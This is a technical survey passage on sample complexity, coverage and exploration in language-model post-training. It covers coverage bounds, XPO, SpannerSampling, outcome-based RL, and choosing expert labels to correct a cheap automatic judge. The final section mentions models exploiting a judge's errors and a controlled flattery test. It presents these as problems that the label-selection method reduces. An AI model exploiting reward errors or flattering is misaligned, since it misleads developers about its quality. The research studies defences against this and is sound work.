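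With no labeller to pay, the cost is the number of responses that the algorithm samples and scores. Let y⋆(x) be the most likely response to prompt x. Huang and colleagues define the base model's coverage as

C_base = E_x[ 1 / π_base(y⋆(x)|x) ],

which is the average number of draws before y⋆ appears. Unlike coverability, C_base describes a single policy. It can be huge when coverability is small, as in the two-response problem on which online DPO fails.

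Their Theorem 3.1 is a lower bound. For some class Π in which every model has coverage of at most order C, any algorithm that gives y⋆ a probability above 1/2 on a fraction 1 − ε of prompts needs at least order

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples. A simple method nearly achieves this. For each prompt it draws about C_base/ε responses, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on the results.

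The lower bound concerns the worst class, and exploration can avoid it if the class has more structure. Theorem 4.3 states that a slightly modified XPO succeeds with about

SEC(Π) · log|Π| / (γ²δ²ε²)

samples, up to logarithms. Here δ is the probability that the final model may still give to other responses, and γ is a margin, such that y⋆ is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other response. C_base does not appear. Neither does an exponential factor in the reward range, because this algorithm can compute its rewards exactly.

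Suppose a base model has a million possible responses to each prompt, gives one of them twice the probability of each of the others, and has log-probabilities linear in ten features. Then C_base is about 500,000. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2, the bound is about a billion samples for the simple method and about 40,000 for XPO, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap can be exponential in the number of features.

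The paper acknowledges that its linear example is artificial. Anyone who knew the base model's parameter vector could sharpen the model by rescaling that vector, and the vector could be computed from the exact log-probabilities of d + 1 responses with suitably independent features. The theorem also requires the class to contain the optimal policy at β = γ/(2 log(2|Y|/δ)), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With 20-token responses, γ = 1 and δ = 1/2, this gives β = 0.0023, well below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1.

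Their experiments measured something close to C_base on real models. They drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models, including Mistral-7B and several from the Phi-3 family, on six sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. For most combinations of model and task, most prompts had at least one response with the correct answer. The two sets of mathematics problems are the most informative, since 50 random guesses at a question with four options would almost certainly include the correct answer.

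However, the average can still be large when the success rate is high on most prompts. If the probability of success is one in ten on 99 per cent of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C_base is about 10,000. The test also counted any response with the correct final answer as a success, while the theorem requires one particular string.

The training experiments used the simple method, not XPO. Training raised accuracy by 1.8 to 19.2 per cent relative to always choosing the base model's most likely next token. The experiments therefore support sharpening but do not test whether a real model's SEC is small.

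### Few labels but many samples

A small SEC limits the number of labels, but a learner may still have to generate a huge number of responses to choose which ones to label. Foster and colleagues count labels and generated responses separately for the log-linear policies described above. They assume that the learner observes a numerical reward for each response it submits, and note that their main algorithms extend easily to comparisons.

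They measure the base model's coverage as the largest ratio

C⋆ = max_{x,y} π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

where π⋆ is the best KL-regularized policy. XPO needs about d²/ε² labels, whatever C⋆ is (leaving out factors for the reward range). But their Theorem 2.1 states that, in the worst case, every algorithm in their framework has to sample at least order

min{ C⋆, e^(R_max/β) }

responses. This holds even if the algorithm may sample from any policy in the class instead of only from π_ref. Exploration can thus replace labels with samples, which are much cheaper when a label requires a person or a slow proof checker, but it cannot make a poor base model irrelevant.

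Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. The number of labels it uses is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and the number of samples is polynomial in C⋆ and the number of labels. It draws extra responses from π_ref during exploration to narrow the search.

The extra sampling appears essential. XPO changes only the training objective, explores with policies from the class and returns one of them. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this type can both use few labels and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with C⋆. So for some log-linear classes, no fast method can find the exact minimum that XPO's guarantee requires in every round. Gradient descent might still find good solutions for the classes that arise in practice.

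Under further assumptions about the features, exploring in several steps reduces the running time, which then depends on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses. If π_ref gives each correct token of a 20-token response a probability of 1/2, it produces the whole response about once in a million attempts, but the coverage coefficient for each token is only 2.

These results all depend on the log-linear form, which Foster and colleagues present as a starting point for understanding nonlinear networks. If the features change during training, neither the label bound nor the running time is guaranteed.

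### Tasks with random outcomes

XPO's guarantee does not cover tools that can return different outputs for the same command. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a coverability-based guarantee without this restriction. Its learner observes only one reward per trajectory, such as whether the final answer was correct, and needs no model of the transitions.

Coverability suits such tasks because random outputs do not increase it by themselves. Suppose an agent uses one of three tools in each of four turns, and each call returns one of 1,000 possible outputs. There are 81 sequences of choices but 81 × 10¹² possible trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its outputs, which the policy does not control, times the probability that the policy makes those choices. For each sequence of choices, the output probabilities add up to 1, so coverability is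 at most 81. Outputs therefore act like extra parts of the prompt. (If the agent also writes free text in each turn, the number of possible choices is again enormous.)

Learning from outcomes is harder than learning from a reward at every step, because the learner has to work out which steps led to the reward. According to *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm must optimize its reward and value functions jointly, and some problems need exponentially more data when only the outcome is visible. The paper also bounds the amount of data needed in terms of coverability, so these must be problems in which coverability is very large or the assumptions about the function classes fail. Learning from preferences instead of outcome rewards is just as statistically efficient. A simpler algorithm works when transitions are deterministic.

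### Choosing which responses to label

GOLF and XPO benefit from a good covering distribution without computing it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) gives a method that computes such a distribution and samples from it. The paper studies training against a cheap automatic judge j that sometimes disagrees with the true reward h. A developer can have experts score a limited number of responses, use the scores to correct the judge, and then train on the corrected reward r. The problem is to choose the distribution ρ from which to draw the responses that the experts score.

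Write π_f for the best KL-regularized policy under a reward f. For a single prompt, Theorem 1 bounds the regret of the final policy by

J_β(π_h) − J_β(π_r) ≤ (1/(2β)) · C(ρ) · Var_ρ(h − r).

(Their β is the inverse of the β used here.) The coverage factor C(ρ) is the largest ratio π_f(y)/ρ(y) over all responses y and all rewards f in a convex class that contains h and r. The bound follows from the formula for regret as an average of variances under intermediate policies, because the variance under each of those policies is at most C(ρ) times the variance under ρ.

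By Theorem 2, the best ρ, called the envelope, is proportional to the highest probability that any π_f gives each response. Its coverage factor is the sum of these probabilities over all responses, which is the coverability of the class of policies π_f. The derivation uses a theorem of Shtarkov's in coding theory.

To make the envelope computable, they assume that h and r differ from j by functions whose values vary by at most S, with a further limit on their variance under π_j. If the variance limit has no effect, the highest probability of a response y is

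π_j(y) / ( π_j(y) + (1 − π_j(y)) · e^(−S/β) ).

Suppose π_j gives one response 99 per cent of the time and each of 100 others 0.01 per cent of the time, with S = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The highest probabilities are nearly 1 for the common response and 0.0146 for each rare one, so coverability is 2.46. Sampling from π_j has a coverage factor of 146. When sampling from the envelope, 59 per cent of the samples are rare responses, on which the judge's errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

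A developer can sample from the envelope without further training by drawing responses from π_j and accepting each with a probability that depends only on π_j(y). The acceptance rate is coverability times e^(−S/β), or 1.7 per cent in the example, so recording it on a real language model gives an estimate of coverability. The estimate applies to the assumed class of rewards, not to every policy that the network could represent.

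Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a case with one good response and K bad ones, which the judge overrates and the base model writes with total probability ε. They assume strong optimization and a correction that changes the judge's scores only on labelled responses. With probability 1 − δ, about 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ) labels from the envelope are then enough to protect the final model from the judge's errors. For K = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 20,000 labels, while about 1.9 million labels on the base model's own responses can still leave the final model exposed. A correction that generalized from one bad response to others could need far fewer labels.

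In the paper's experiments on writing clinical notes and a controlled test of flattery, labels from the envelope reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, but labels on the base model's responses did not. The paper acknowledges that developers usually cannot verify how far the true reward differs from the judge's.

The formula also shows that this assumption restricts the class very little when texts are long. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 1/2 has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If all responses are this unlikely, S = 1 and β = 0.1, the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response y is about 22,000 times π_j(y). Coverability is then e^(S/β), the largest value it can have for this class, and the envelope is almost identical to π_j.
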